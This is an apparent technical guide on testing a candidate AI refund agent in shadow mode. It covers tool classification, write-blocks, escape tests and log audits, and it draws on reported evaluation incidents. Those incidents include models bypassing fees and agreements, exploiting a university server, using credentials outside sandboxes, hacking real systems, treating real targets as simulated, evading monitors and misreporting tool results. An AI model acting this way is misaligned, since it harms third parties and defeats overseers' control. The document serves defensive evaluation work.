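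Reading a message can also cause staff to miss it. IMAP, a common standard for reading email on a server, lets a program fetch a message with or without marking it as seen. If the candidate's tool marks it as seen, employees who work from a list of unread messages may never answer the customer. Fixing this takes only a small change to the tool's code, once someone knows it is needed.

A search can disclose confidential text. A candidate checking whether a product has a common fault might paste the customer's whole complaint into a web search, including a name and address. The search doesn't change the shop's data, but the search company now has the text and the shop can't take it back. The Claude models that used link shorteners to fetch long web addresses raise a similar problem. Creating a short link is a write, even if the model only does it to read a page, because it stores the full address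 and any private text it contains in another company's database.

### Data behind an agreement or a fee

Some of the cases that Anthropic published in October 2026 began with a model trying to fetch data. In one case described by ITmedia, a website required visitors to accept a data-use agreement, and Claude Mythos 5 used an application on the same site to accept it and obtained the data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports two cases in which the same model reached public data without paying the fee for it. One involved a local government's property data during an evaluation, and the other involved a state agency's database while the model was working for an Anthropic researcher.

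A recorder that classed the model's web access as read-only would have allowed all three, and a check that looked only for changed data would have missed their consequences. The model accepted a data-use agreement on its own, and such an agreement can limit how an organisation stores or shares the data. The fee cases may have changed no record, but the public bodies did not receive the payment they ask for.

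Paying the fee would not have solved the problem in a shadow run, because a payment is a write. A shop testing a browsing agent should therefore stop the run at any page that prompts for an agreement, a payment or a login, and record that the candidate reached that page.

Anthropic first cut off live internet access for only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It has since extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It also dropped some public evaluations and took others offline. For now, Anthropic is giving up the realism of live web reads in its evaluations. A shop whose candidate agent only looks up orders in the shop's own database has much less reason to give up live reads.

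### Tools that are hard to class

Some tools both read and write. For example, "find_or_create_customer" returns an existing record or adds one if none exists. If the recorder lets it run, some customers get duplicate records, but blocking it takes away a lookup the candidate needs. The best solution is to split the tool so that the search runs on the snapshot and any new record goes into the overlay.

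General tools have no fixed class. A shell, which runs whatever command the agent types, can list files or delete them, and a browser can open a page or place an order. In an extreme example from Anthropic's report, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's public analysis tool returned an error. The model then exploited a flaw in the university's software and ran the calculation on the university's server. Labelling web access "read" or "write" in advance would have done little to predict this.

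A message to another agent can have real consequences even if it only asks a question. If the candidate asks the warehouse's agent whether it has a replacement for the broken item, that agent may reserve the replacement or prepare a parcel as well as answer. The recorder captures only the question, and the reservation happens through tools it doesn't control. The team should block such messages unless the other agent is also running in a copy.

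The candidate's memory can carry the effects of one run into the next. Suppose it saves the note "refunded $45 on order A-2291" after a refund that the recorder withheld. When the same customer writes again a week later, the candidate reads the note and treats the refund as real. If the incumbent sent a replacement instead, the second test starts from a false history. If both agents share one memory, the incumbent may tell the real customer about a refund that never happened.

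Erasing the memory after each run prevents this, but then the team can't test how well the candidate uses its memory. It is better to start each run with a private copy of the incumbent's memory, which reflects what really happened, and delete the copy at the end. This works only if both agents can use notes in the same form.

### Ways of classing tools

The easiest way to tell reads from writes is by the tool's name. Tools whose names begin with "get", "list" or "search" count as reads, and the rest count as writes. This works for well-named tools, but it fails for "get_or_create_customer" and for any lookup that somebody later extends with a write without renaming it.

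Another option is for people who know a tool to declare how risky it is. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, describe a system that the internet company Cloudflare built for its own agents. Cloudflare's agents reach their tools through 27 servers, all of which began as read-only. When employees wanted agents that could act, the company gave every tool one of four levels:

| Level | Cloudflare's examples |
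|---|---|
| Read Only | Search issues, view a proposed code change |
| Minimal Impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read |
| Contained Write | Add a comment, update a field, send an email |
| Critical | Merge code, start a production deployment, delete records in bulk |

WriteGuard passes a read-only call through unchanged. For a contained write such as a comment, it adds a label showing that an agent wrote it, runs the tool and records the event. Cloudflare has classified the tool that merges code as critical and disabled it, so WriteGuard blocks any call to that tool before it runs, and records the attempt.

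These levels suit live work, where the company wants agents to send some emails and only dangerous actions need a person's approval. In a shadow run, they would let the candidate's email reach the customer. A team that has such levels can reuse them by allowing only Read Only tools to run and sending calls from the other three levels to the recorder. It still has to check whether any Read Only tools charge fees, take locks or disclose information.

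The levels also describe single calls, but damage can come from many calls together. Roe-Meschke and Johnson open with an imagined agent that closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon, although updating one field of one ticket is only a contained write. Lookups can also cause damage through volume, so a live lookup needs a limit on calls per run or per day as well as a class.

Classifying calls by their arguments means checking what action the arguments specify. This is useful for a database tool that accepts commands in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, because SELECT normally reads data and UPDATE writes it. But a SELECT command can call a stored function that changes data, and you can't tell from a shell command such as "run report.py" what the script contains. Checking arguments can therefore catch obvious writes, but it can't establish that the other calls are harmless.

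Classing by destination sorts calls by where they go, regardless of their content. The same refund request is harmless when sent to a payment test account but not when sent to the live account. This is the best method for a shell or a browser, because the team can put the tool in a container that reaches only copies of the live systems and then allow any command. It works less well for the order system, where lookups and changes often go to the same address. The shop therefore needs to class its named tools by declaration and its general tools by destination, with argument checks as an addition to either.

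### A classification for the refund agent

The refund agent started with four tools. A more capable candidate might also have the others in this table:

| Tool | What a call can change | Treatment in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Access log, possibly a lock | Answer from the snapshot and overlay |
| Read the customer's messages | Unread marks | Answer from the snapshot |
| Search the shop's returns policy | Access log | Run live, with a limit on calls |
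| Check an address with an outside company | Fees, quotas | Reuse the incumbent's result, otherwise run live up to a daily limit |
| Search the web | Discloses the search text | Block if the text contains customer details |
| Find or create a customer record | May add a record | Search the snapshot, create in the overlay |
| Issue a refund | The customer's money, the ledger | Record, then apply to the overlay or a test account |
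| Send an email | What the customer knows | Record, then send to a mail catcher |
| Close a ticket | The ticket, automatic notices | Record, then apply to the overlay |
| Ask the warehouse's agent | Anything that agent can do | Record and return a simulated answer |
| Save a note to memory | Later runs | Save to a private copy and delete it afterwards |
| Use a shell or browser | Anything within reach | Run in a container that reaches only copies |
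| Any tool not listed | Unknown | Record and return an error |

A rough calculation supports blocking calls to unlisted tools, as in the last row, even if most new tools turn out to be lookups. Suppose wrongly blocking a harmless call spoils a run worth $1 in model fees and staff time, and wrongly allowing a real write costs $45. If *p* is the probability that a call to an unlisted tool has consequences, allowing it costs 45*p* dollars on average, and blocking it costs 1 − *p*. Blocking is cheaper whenever *p* is more than 1/46, or about 2%. These figures are illustrative, and the $45 covers only the refund itself, not any other costs of issuing it wrongly.

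The log shows when a lookup was wrongly blocked, but a wrongly allowed write looks like a successful lookup, so the team may first hear of it from a customer. KEP-576 proposed a cautious default for Kubernetes, which would assume that a webhook can't handle dry runs until its author declares that it can.

Blocking by default would still ruin a trial if half of the candidate's ordinary lookups were missing from the table. The team can prevent this by classifying every tool the incumbent used in the previous month before any others. It should also tie each classification to a version of the tool. If a developer changes the order lookup to record who last viewed the order, for example, the tool should count as unlisted until somebody checks it again.

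## Where the block must stand and how to check that it held

A team that has classified every tool correctly still needs a way to enforce the classes. A structural write-block is a barrier outside the model that stops consequential calls regardless of the model's output. The team can build it into the agent's code, a gateway between the agent and its tools, the credentials the agent holds, or the network. Each location blocks some calls that the others miss.

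### Four places for the block

A wrapper is code in the agent's own program that runs in place of a tool, as in Katta's library. A gateway is a separate server that receives the agent's tool calls and decides which to forward. Credentials are the passwords and keys that identify the agent to other systems and determine what it may do there. A network rule limits which addresses the agent's machine can connect to.

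| Place | Information available about a call | What gets past | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Tool, full arguments, step in the run | Requests that other code sends directly | The real tool runs, perhaps with no log entry |
| Gateway | Tool, full arguments, which agent called | Requests by another route, writes inside a tool classed as a read | A crash leaves the agent without tools; a wrong entry in the table lets a write through |
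| Credentials | Account, requested operation | Writes with another key, writes by a service that uses its own account | Too few rights and lookups fail; too many and writes succeed |
| Network | Destination, amount of traffic, rarely the content | Writes to an address the agent also needs for lookups | Too strict and the run stops; too loose and the agent can reach strangers' systems |

The differences matter most when the candidate does something the team hadn't planned for. Suppose it has a shell, and when the refund tool is slow, it writes a short script that sends the refund request straight to the payment provider. The wrapper doesn't run, because the script never calls the refund tool, and the gateway doesn't receive the request. The network rule allows the request because the agent also looks up payments at the provider's address. The provider rejects the request if the agent's key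 allows only lookups, but if the key allows refunds, the customer gets a second $45 and the recorder's log shows nothing.

A wrapper is still a convenient place to record what the candidate tried to do. A gateway has nearly the same information and keeps its log on a different machine from the agent. If the gateway crashes, the run stops. A wrapper failure can be more dangerous, because programmers often write code that records an error and continues. That is sensible when a logging function breaks, but here it may run the real refund tool. However, a gateway can block every write only if the agent has no other route to its tools, so it also needs a network rule or restricted credentials.

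### Read-only credentials

Databases such as PostgreSQL check an account's rights at every command. The administrator can create an account for the candidate, say "shadow_reader", that can read the order and customer tables but not add, change or delete anything. If that account sends a command to mark order A-2291 as refunded, the database returns "permission denied" and leaves the order unchanged, whether the command came from the refund tool, a script or a second agent with the same password. The main argument for credentials is that a read-only account also rejects writes that nobody foresaw, while a recorder depends on somebody having classed each tool correctly.

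The account also keeps the candidate from holding up the incumbent's refund by locking rows with "FOR UPDATE", because PostgreSQL allows that lock only if the account has the right to change the rows. A lookup tool that takes such a lock will fail until somebody rewrites it.

An account labeled read-only can sometimes still write. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes a session read-only by default, but the session can switch it off with one command, so the team should withhold write permission from the account. Some stored functions run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so an account without write permission can still change data by calling one.

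A read-only database account for the candidate leaves a larger gap: it has no effect if the candidate never connects to the database itself. The candidate may instead call the order system, which connects with its own account and full rights. The order system therefore has to check a key that belongs to the candidate. If it can't issue read-only keys, the team has to rely on the recorder or gateway for that tool.

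With outside companies, the team depends on the access controls each company offers. Some payment providers issue restricted keys that can look up payments but can't refund them. The candidate has nothing to look up at the mail service, so it needs no key there.

A read-only key also gives little protection if the agent can reach a more powerful one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Claude models used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model should do this much less often when handling an ordinary refund request.

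An agent can also find keys that nobody recognized as keys. In the two cases where Mythos 5 reached public data without paying the fee, it used access tokens that the websites supplied to visitors, according to Search Engine Journal. The safest arrangement for the shop is to give the candidate no keys and have the gateway hold the read-only keys, adding the right one to each lookup. Anthropic similarly asks outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment.

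### A recorder above read-only credentials

Read-only credentials alone have the same drawback as a stub that refuses every refund, because the team never sees the email that would have followed. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI noted that unexpected tool failures often cause misalignment, and a shadow run with only read-only keys would fail this way at almost every write. A reviewer could then blame the candidate for misconduct that the test provoked.

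The team can avoid this by putting the intent recorder in front of the credentials. Three calls show how the two work together:

1. The candidate asks for the $45 refund. The recorder logs the request, applies it to the overlay and returns a confirmation. Nothing reaches the payment provider, so there is no refusal.
2. The candidate looks up the returns policy. The recorder forwards the lookup with a read-only key, and the candidate gets the real text.
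3. The candidate calls "get_customer", which the table lists as a read. A developer has recently extended the tool so that it also updates a "last contacted" date, and the tool passes the candidate's key to the database. The recorder forwards the call, the database rejects the update, and the candidate gets an error.

In the third call, the shop loses one run but the customer's record doesn't change. The team also learns from the refusal that its table is wrong. If the recorder is working, the read-only account should never produce a refusal, so even one is worth investigating. The team should leave that run out of its comparison, because the candidate's later steps respond to an error it wouldn't have encountered in service.

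The last part of the arrangement is a network rule that lets the candidate's machine connect only to the recorder and the model provider. The script in the earlier example could not then reach the payment provider. Anthropic recommends nearly the same set-up for security tests, with no internet access by default and a single outside connection, to the model.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

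These barriers work only if they are in place. The break-ins described earlier happened through an open internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes that connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Anthropic was using. The models didn't have to break out of anything, and neither company knew of the misconfiguration until late July. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in another evaluation built by Irregular.

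Other tests had similar faults. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also had internet access by mistake in a test with Irregular and broke into a real website. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none of these cases compromised outside systems.

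Finding the incidents afterwards took far more work than checking the connection beforehand would have. After its first review missed the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those, found the same four incidents and identified no others as serious. One attempt to reach an outside address before the first run might have revealed the fault. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

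The four incidents involved only seven runs, but that count is weak evidence of how many runs had an open connection, because a break-in also requires a model that misuses the connection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on for its security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. These were hacking exercises with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so the rate doesn't carry over to a refund agent. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard and now says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

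Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that many people in his field would see Anthropic's mistake as "sloppy" (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). He said security companies routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes, and the industry expects them to make sure the sandboxes work.

The faults also went unnoticed for months. In late July, Anthropic found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated back to April. It found the January incident in August. It learned of the false police tip of 18 July on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

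At least the first three incidents were not hard to find once Anthropic looked. It began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from the rest afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the activity either.

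A shop can't rely on customers to report a fault, since someone who receives $45 twice has little reason to complain. At 100 requests a day, 72 days is 7,200 runs. If a mistake let every refund through and every request led to a $45 refund, the shop would pay out $324,000 before anyone looked. With a daily check, it would lose at most $4,500.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, may publish an independent account of the incidents. Anthropic has given it access to transcripts and staff for an investigation that will initially last eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published findings from it yet. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, notes that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was separate from the investigation. In August METR (2026) reported that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own evaluations,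 but this was based on an initial scan, and Anthropic's initial scan missed the January incident.

Anthropic put its block in the network by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This would have prevented the police tip without anyone having to decide which forms are harmless. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's automatic detection and blocking tools blocked all the reported cases when tested on them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew about those cases. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since restored internet access.

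### Testing the block before a run

Under Anthropic's August guidance, outside testers should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Before they begin, they should also have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to get out, telling it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should do this under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish when the intended way is unavailable.

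A candidate with a shell or a browser needs an escape test like this. For one with four named tools, the shop can use an ordinary script that attempts a few harmless writes:

```
From the candidate's machine, going around the recorder:
    change the note on test order T-1      expect: permission denied
    refund 1 cent on test payment P-1      expect: not permitted
    connect to a server the team owns      expect: no connection

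From the candidate's machine, through the recorder:
    refund 1 cent on test payment P-1      expect: confirmation, log entry,

no refund at the provider

From a staff account:
    change the note on test order T-1      expect: success
```

The order, payment and server all belong to the team. If the block fails, the result is a changed note or a one-cent refund to the shop's own card. The script has to run on the candidate's machine with the candidate's access, because a test from an engineer's laptop would check the engineer's permissions. If the network rule works, the first two attempts won't reach the order system or the payment provider, so the team also has to try the read-only keys from the gateway, which can reach both.

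The staff account's change is a control. A write can also fail because someone mistyped the order number or the order system is down, and the block would then seem to work without having been tested. If the staff account can make the same change a moment later, the candidate was probably refused because it lacks the rights. The error message also has to be about permissions, so "permission denied" counts as a pass but "order not found" doesn't.

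If any forbidden write succeeds, the run doesn't start. Repeating the script after the run catches faults that appear during the run, such as an administrator giving the candidate's account more rights.

### Comparing the logs

The recorder logs only the calls that reach it, so its log can't reveal writes that bypassed it. To find those, the team needs to compare that log with the audit log of each system of record, which lists every change and the account that made it. Some databases don't keep an audit log until an administrator turns it on. The candidate also needs its own account, because if it shares the incumbent's, the team can't tell from the audit log which of them issued a refund.

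| Recorder's log | Audit log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A withheld refund | The incumbent's refund only | The block held |
| A withheld refund | A refund from the candidate's account as well | Some other code sent the same request by another route |
| No withheld write | A refused write from the candidate's account | The recorder missed the write and the credentials stopped it |
| No withheld write | A completed write from the candidate's account | The recorder and the credentials both failed |
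| No withheld write | A write from an account nobody can explain | The candidate may have found another key |

To catch the case in the last row, the team has to start from the real changes and find out who made each one. If the payment provider lists 41 refunds for the day and the incumbent and the staff issued 40 of them, the team has to find out where the other one came from, even if the recorder's log looks perfect. The team can check sent messages the same way, using the mail service's list. Both lists come from outside companies, so the candidate can't edit them unless it has a key that permits edits.

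### Watching traffic during the run

A daily comparison finds an escaped write only after it has happened. During the run, a program outside the candidate's machine can record every connection the machine tries to open. If the recorder and the model's supplier are the only permitted destinations, an attempt to reach any other address is a reason to stop the run. This check doesn't reveal the contents of encrypted messages, so it would miss a write sent to a permitted address.

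Checking traffic doesn't depend on the model's explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. They caught the other cases but would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

### Testing the switch to live operation

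If the trial succeeds, the team gives the candidate real work by setting the recorder to execute writes and replacing the read-only keys. If somebody does this too early, the candidate and the incumbent both pay the same customers. It is safer to require both changes and have different people make them, so that one wrong setting doesn't let a write through. Anthropic is building controls for the similar risk that its employees accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards than intended.

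The switch can also fail in the other direction. If the recorder stays in shadow mode after the candidate takes over, it keeps confirming refunds that never happen. If the mail service is already live, customers receive emails about refunds they won't get. The candidate's own log looks normal, so the shop may learn of the fault only when customers complain.

The team can test the block by requesting a one-cent refund on its own payment. In shadow mode, the request should leave the provider's records unchanged. In live mode, the same request should produce exactly one refund. After the team switches back to shadow mode, another request should produce no refund.

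Each run should keep the mode it started in. A run that began in shadow mode may already contain an invented refund number, and if the candidate goes live halfway through, it could email that number to a real customer. The shop also has to decide which agent handles each new ticket, or both may pay the same customer on the first day.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

With these checks in place, the team can apply the earlier reasoning about clean runs to escaped writes. Let *p* be the probability that a run contains an escaped write, and assume for now that the runs are independent and that the team would notice every escape. The probability of seeing none in 3,000 runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

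(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3000</sup> ≈ 0.000998

A team that sees no escapes in *n* runs can put the escape rate below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 runs, which the shop needs 30 days to collect, that limit is about 0.1%.

If the checks detect only a share *d* of escapes, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*), so the rate is below 0.2% if they catch half. If nobody reads the audit logs, *d* is close to zero and a clean record gives almost no evidence that the block held. Anthropic was in roughly that position before 23 July, when it knew of no break-ins because it hadn't yet searched for them.

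The team can measure *d* by planting escapes. One engineer makes 20 real writes to test orders at random times, through the candidate's account, which is given extra rights for the test, and doesn't tell the people who compare the logs. If they find all 20, the team can be 95% confident that the checks catch at least 86% of escapes of that kind, since 0.86<sup>20</sup> is about 0.05. The limit on the escape rate then rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the team can be at least 90% confident in the combined result. The result doesn't apply to escapes unlike the planted ones.

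The assumption that runs are independent is harder to defend. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents came from the same evaluation and attacked the same target. In the shop, a wrong key affects every run until somebody replaces it, and a month of clean runs with the old key gives no evidence about the new one. The team should therefore restart the count whenever it changes the recorder, the keys or the network rules.

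Trying a forbidden write before each run is a much better check for a wrong key than the count, because it reveals the fault before the first run. It also works if the candidate never tries to bypass the recorder. 3,000 runs may have stayed clean only because the candidate never tried, and an updated model might do so on its first day.

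## Whether a blocked run shows what the agent would do live

A team can block every write, check that the block held, and still misjudge the candidate. When the recorder returns an invented refund confirmation, the candidate writes an email about a refund that was never made, and no customer will ever answer it. The objection to blocked runs is that from the first faked reply on, the candidate is no longer responding to the real shop, so the run may not show how it would behave there.

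### How quickly a run leaves its live course

Suppose each faked reply has a 90% chance of keeping the run on the course it would have taken live, independently of the others. After *n* faked replies, the probability that the run is still on that course is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 59% for five replies. In the refund case, the agent tries to send the email after one faked reply, tries to close the ticket after two and gives its final answer after three, so the chance that the run is still on course is 90% at the email, 81% at the ticket and 73% at the final answer.

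Better faked replies help a lot in short runs. If each reply has a 99% chance of keeping the run on course, a run with five faked replies stays on course 95% of the time, but a coding task with 100 does so only 37% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, and the replies are unlikely to be independent. One missing file can start a coding agent on a long search, so one bad reply leads to ten odd steps. A run can also recover if the candidate rereads the order and the overlay shows the right balance, in which case an odd confirmation earlier may no longer matter. Some departures are trivial, such as an email that opens with "Hello" instead of "Hi".

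A related experiment in *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon an agent's log stops describing what a different agent would do. Gonuguntla stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt their working environment at that point, and had either the same model or a different one continue with real tools. When a different model took over 30% of the way through, its first action differed from the log in 74% to 77% of cases. On average, the first difference came after only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged actions. For takeovers at 70%, it came after 34% to 39%.

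Some of this is ordinary variation, since even the same model departed from its own log under settings meant to make its output repeatable. After an early restart, it matched 27% to 74% of the remaining logged actions before first differing, depending on the model and how it was served. The measure also compares the exact text of commands, so it counts two commands as different even when they do the same thing. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks.

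The experiment shows how soon the incumbent's log can stop supplying replies, but it doesn't measure the damage that faked replies do, because the tools were real. Gonuguntla also used the models' earlier logs to predict which switched runs would succeed. The predictions missed all three runs that succeeded and wrongly included two others.

A copy can also differ from the original in ways that nobody checks. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran recorded programs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. In one case, two reconstructions matched in printed output, database contents and the test's verdict. Liu and Lu then logged out of a session in each and tried to add a playlist using an earlier login token. One reconstruction accepted the playlist and the other refused it, because they had issued login tokens differently and the database didn't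 record that. A shop's overlay could likewise show the correct $75 on the order and still lead the candidate to an error two calls later.

### What can be compared with the incumbent

Until the first faked reply, the candidate has seen only real data, so the team can compare its decisions directly with the incumbent's. If the incumbent refunded $45 and the candidate tries to refund $54, the recorder did not cause the difference. The team can also compare which records each agent looked up first and whether each decided to give a refund.

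This works only if both agents had the same information. tianpan.co advises saving everything the model saw, including retrieved documents, tool responses and notes from earlier conversations. Rebuilding it later could change the test, because somebody may have edited the returns policy since. The shop should also avoid changing the instructions and the model in the same trial, or it won't know which change produced the $54.

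After the first faked reply, a blocked run shows what the agent would do if the faked replies were real. The candidate's email shows what it would write if a $45 refund had gone through and the provider had confirmed it in the stub's words. It can be compared with the incumbent's email if the incumbent also refunded $45. If the incumbent sent a replacement item instead, the two emails should differ, and the difference doesn't count against either agent.

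| What the candidate did | What it was responding to | Comparison with the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order and asked for a refund | Real data | Direct |
| Emailed the customer about the refund | An invented confirmation | Only if the incumbent made the same refund |
| Asked for the refund a second time | An order that may not show the first refund | Check for a fault in the stub or overlay first |
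| Answered the customer's next message | A simulated customer, or a real one answering the incumbent | None, or very weak |

A team might therefore compare later steps only on tickets where both agents made the same first write. That is fair to the candidate on each ticket, but these tickets are likely to be easier than average, since the agents agreed on them. A candidate that handles them well may do worse on the others. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar criticism of studies that compare tasks where an agent chose to use a tool with tasks where it didn't. The agent's choices sorted the tasks into groups, so the difference between the groups doesn't measure the tool's effect.

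Customers are harder to imitate than payment systems. If the candidate emails to ask whether the customer would prefer a replacement, the team has to end the run or have a language model play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated customer. Simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. With them, agents looked worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so a team can't correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that automatic graders may disagree with real people about whether a conversation went well.

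An agent can also act differently each time it runs on the same input. Suppose the incumbent refunds $45 in 90% of runs on the same ticket and $40 in the rest. Two independent runs then give different amounts 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the incumbent itself would fail Katta's rule of accepting a new agent when 95% of its actions match the old one's.

The shop can measure this by sending a second copy of the incumbent through the same recorder, as Gonuguntla did by restarting each run with its original model. If the shadow copy differs from the real incumbent on 18% of tickets and the candidate differs on 20%, the trial shows little difference between the agents. The shadow copy also tests the recorder. If the shadow copy keeps requesting second refunds and the real incumbent never does, the faked replies are the likely cause.

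### OpenAI's forecasts and their errors

OpenAI used the same idea to find out where its forecasts went wrong. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They again had a new model continue conversations held with an older one. A language model graded the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad responses was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release.

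Such a forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the test environment differs from the live one. To separate these, the researchers compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- *F*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4's responses to conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2.
- *S*, from GPT-5.4's regenerated responses to conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself.
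- *L*, the live rate after release.

*F* and *S* come from the same model and the same test environment, so any difference between them comes from the inputs. *S* and *L* come from the same model and the same kind of inputs, so the difference comes from the environment. The two errors multiply:

*F*/*L* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*L*)

They can also cancel. If the new inputs double the measured rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

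Some forecasts were very good. GPT-5.2 had misreported what its tools returned, or invented results, in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The researchers forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the live rate was 207. They did much worse on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They forecast that the rate would fall from 11 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

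Differences in the environment caused most of this error and most of the other large ones. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test software generated responses differently from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. A shop with a similar pattern of errors would gain more from making the tools' replies more realistic than from collecting fresher tickets. A 2.5-fold error would still matter, because a forecast of one wrong refund per 1,000 tickets could mean two or three.

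The researchers also compared the forecasts with a simple guess that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one. The simulation beat this guess for 11 of 20 behaviours but was no better on average. Where a rate had changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 comparisons. This makes it more useful as a warning of change than as a precise estimate. The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results.

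The method's main limitation for shadow runs is that it regenerates only one response. Faked replies don't build up, so the results are most relevant to the part of a refund run before the first write. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but those experiments used chats. With the tool simulator described earlier, GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour on coding work were similar to its real ones. That is encouraging, but the simulator could consult the original run, which helps most when the same model is repeating its own work.

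A model's own earlier steps can also change what it does next, even if every tool reply is accurate. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope into the transcript of one of the break-ins. Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder was three turns back. A test of single responses could therefore make an agent look more obedient than it is later in a long run.

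### When the candidate can tell that it is a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this may change what they do. To measure how recognisable tests are, OpenAI asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.38% of production conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations. It often recognised evaluations by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". On this and two related measures, the rates for simulated deployment were within 2.6 times those for production.

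A shadow run should share much of this advantage, because its tickets come from real customers. But the recorder can add clues that the run isn't live. Katta's default stub labels each reply "shadow", and the refund number in the earlier log entry, re_shadow_0412_2, also contains the word. The recorder should return a number in the payment provider's usual format and keep the link to the run in its log, where the candidate can't read it. Istio adds "-shadow" to the names of copied servers, so those names need the same care.

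Anthropic's experiments show why such clues matter. In September 2026, it published simulated versions of the security exercises in which its models had broken into real systems through a misconfigured connection. The simulated exercises could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored software package or breaking into someone else's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

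The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. This could mean that they would have behaved well on real systems, or that they use "this is only a simulation" as an excuse and might use it on real systems too. The original incidents support the second interpretation for Mythos 5, which called the real internet a simulation while attacking it, but provide less evidence about the newer models. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably inflated, because the program running each exercise tried to provoke misconduct, and that nobody knows how often such impossible tasks arise in real use.

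Asking the candidate what it would do in reality doesn't settle the question. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tools to reconstruct the incident in AISI's own security tests in which Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer of a public software project. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of this evidence, Mythos 5 more often said correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued its task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm.

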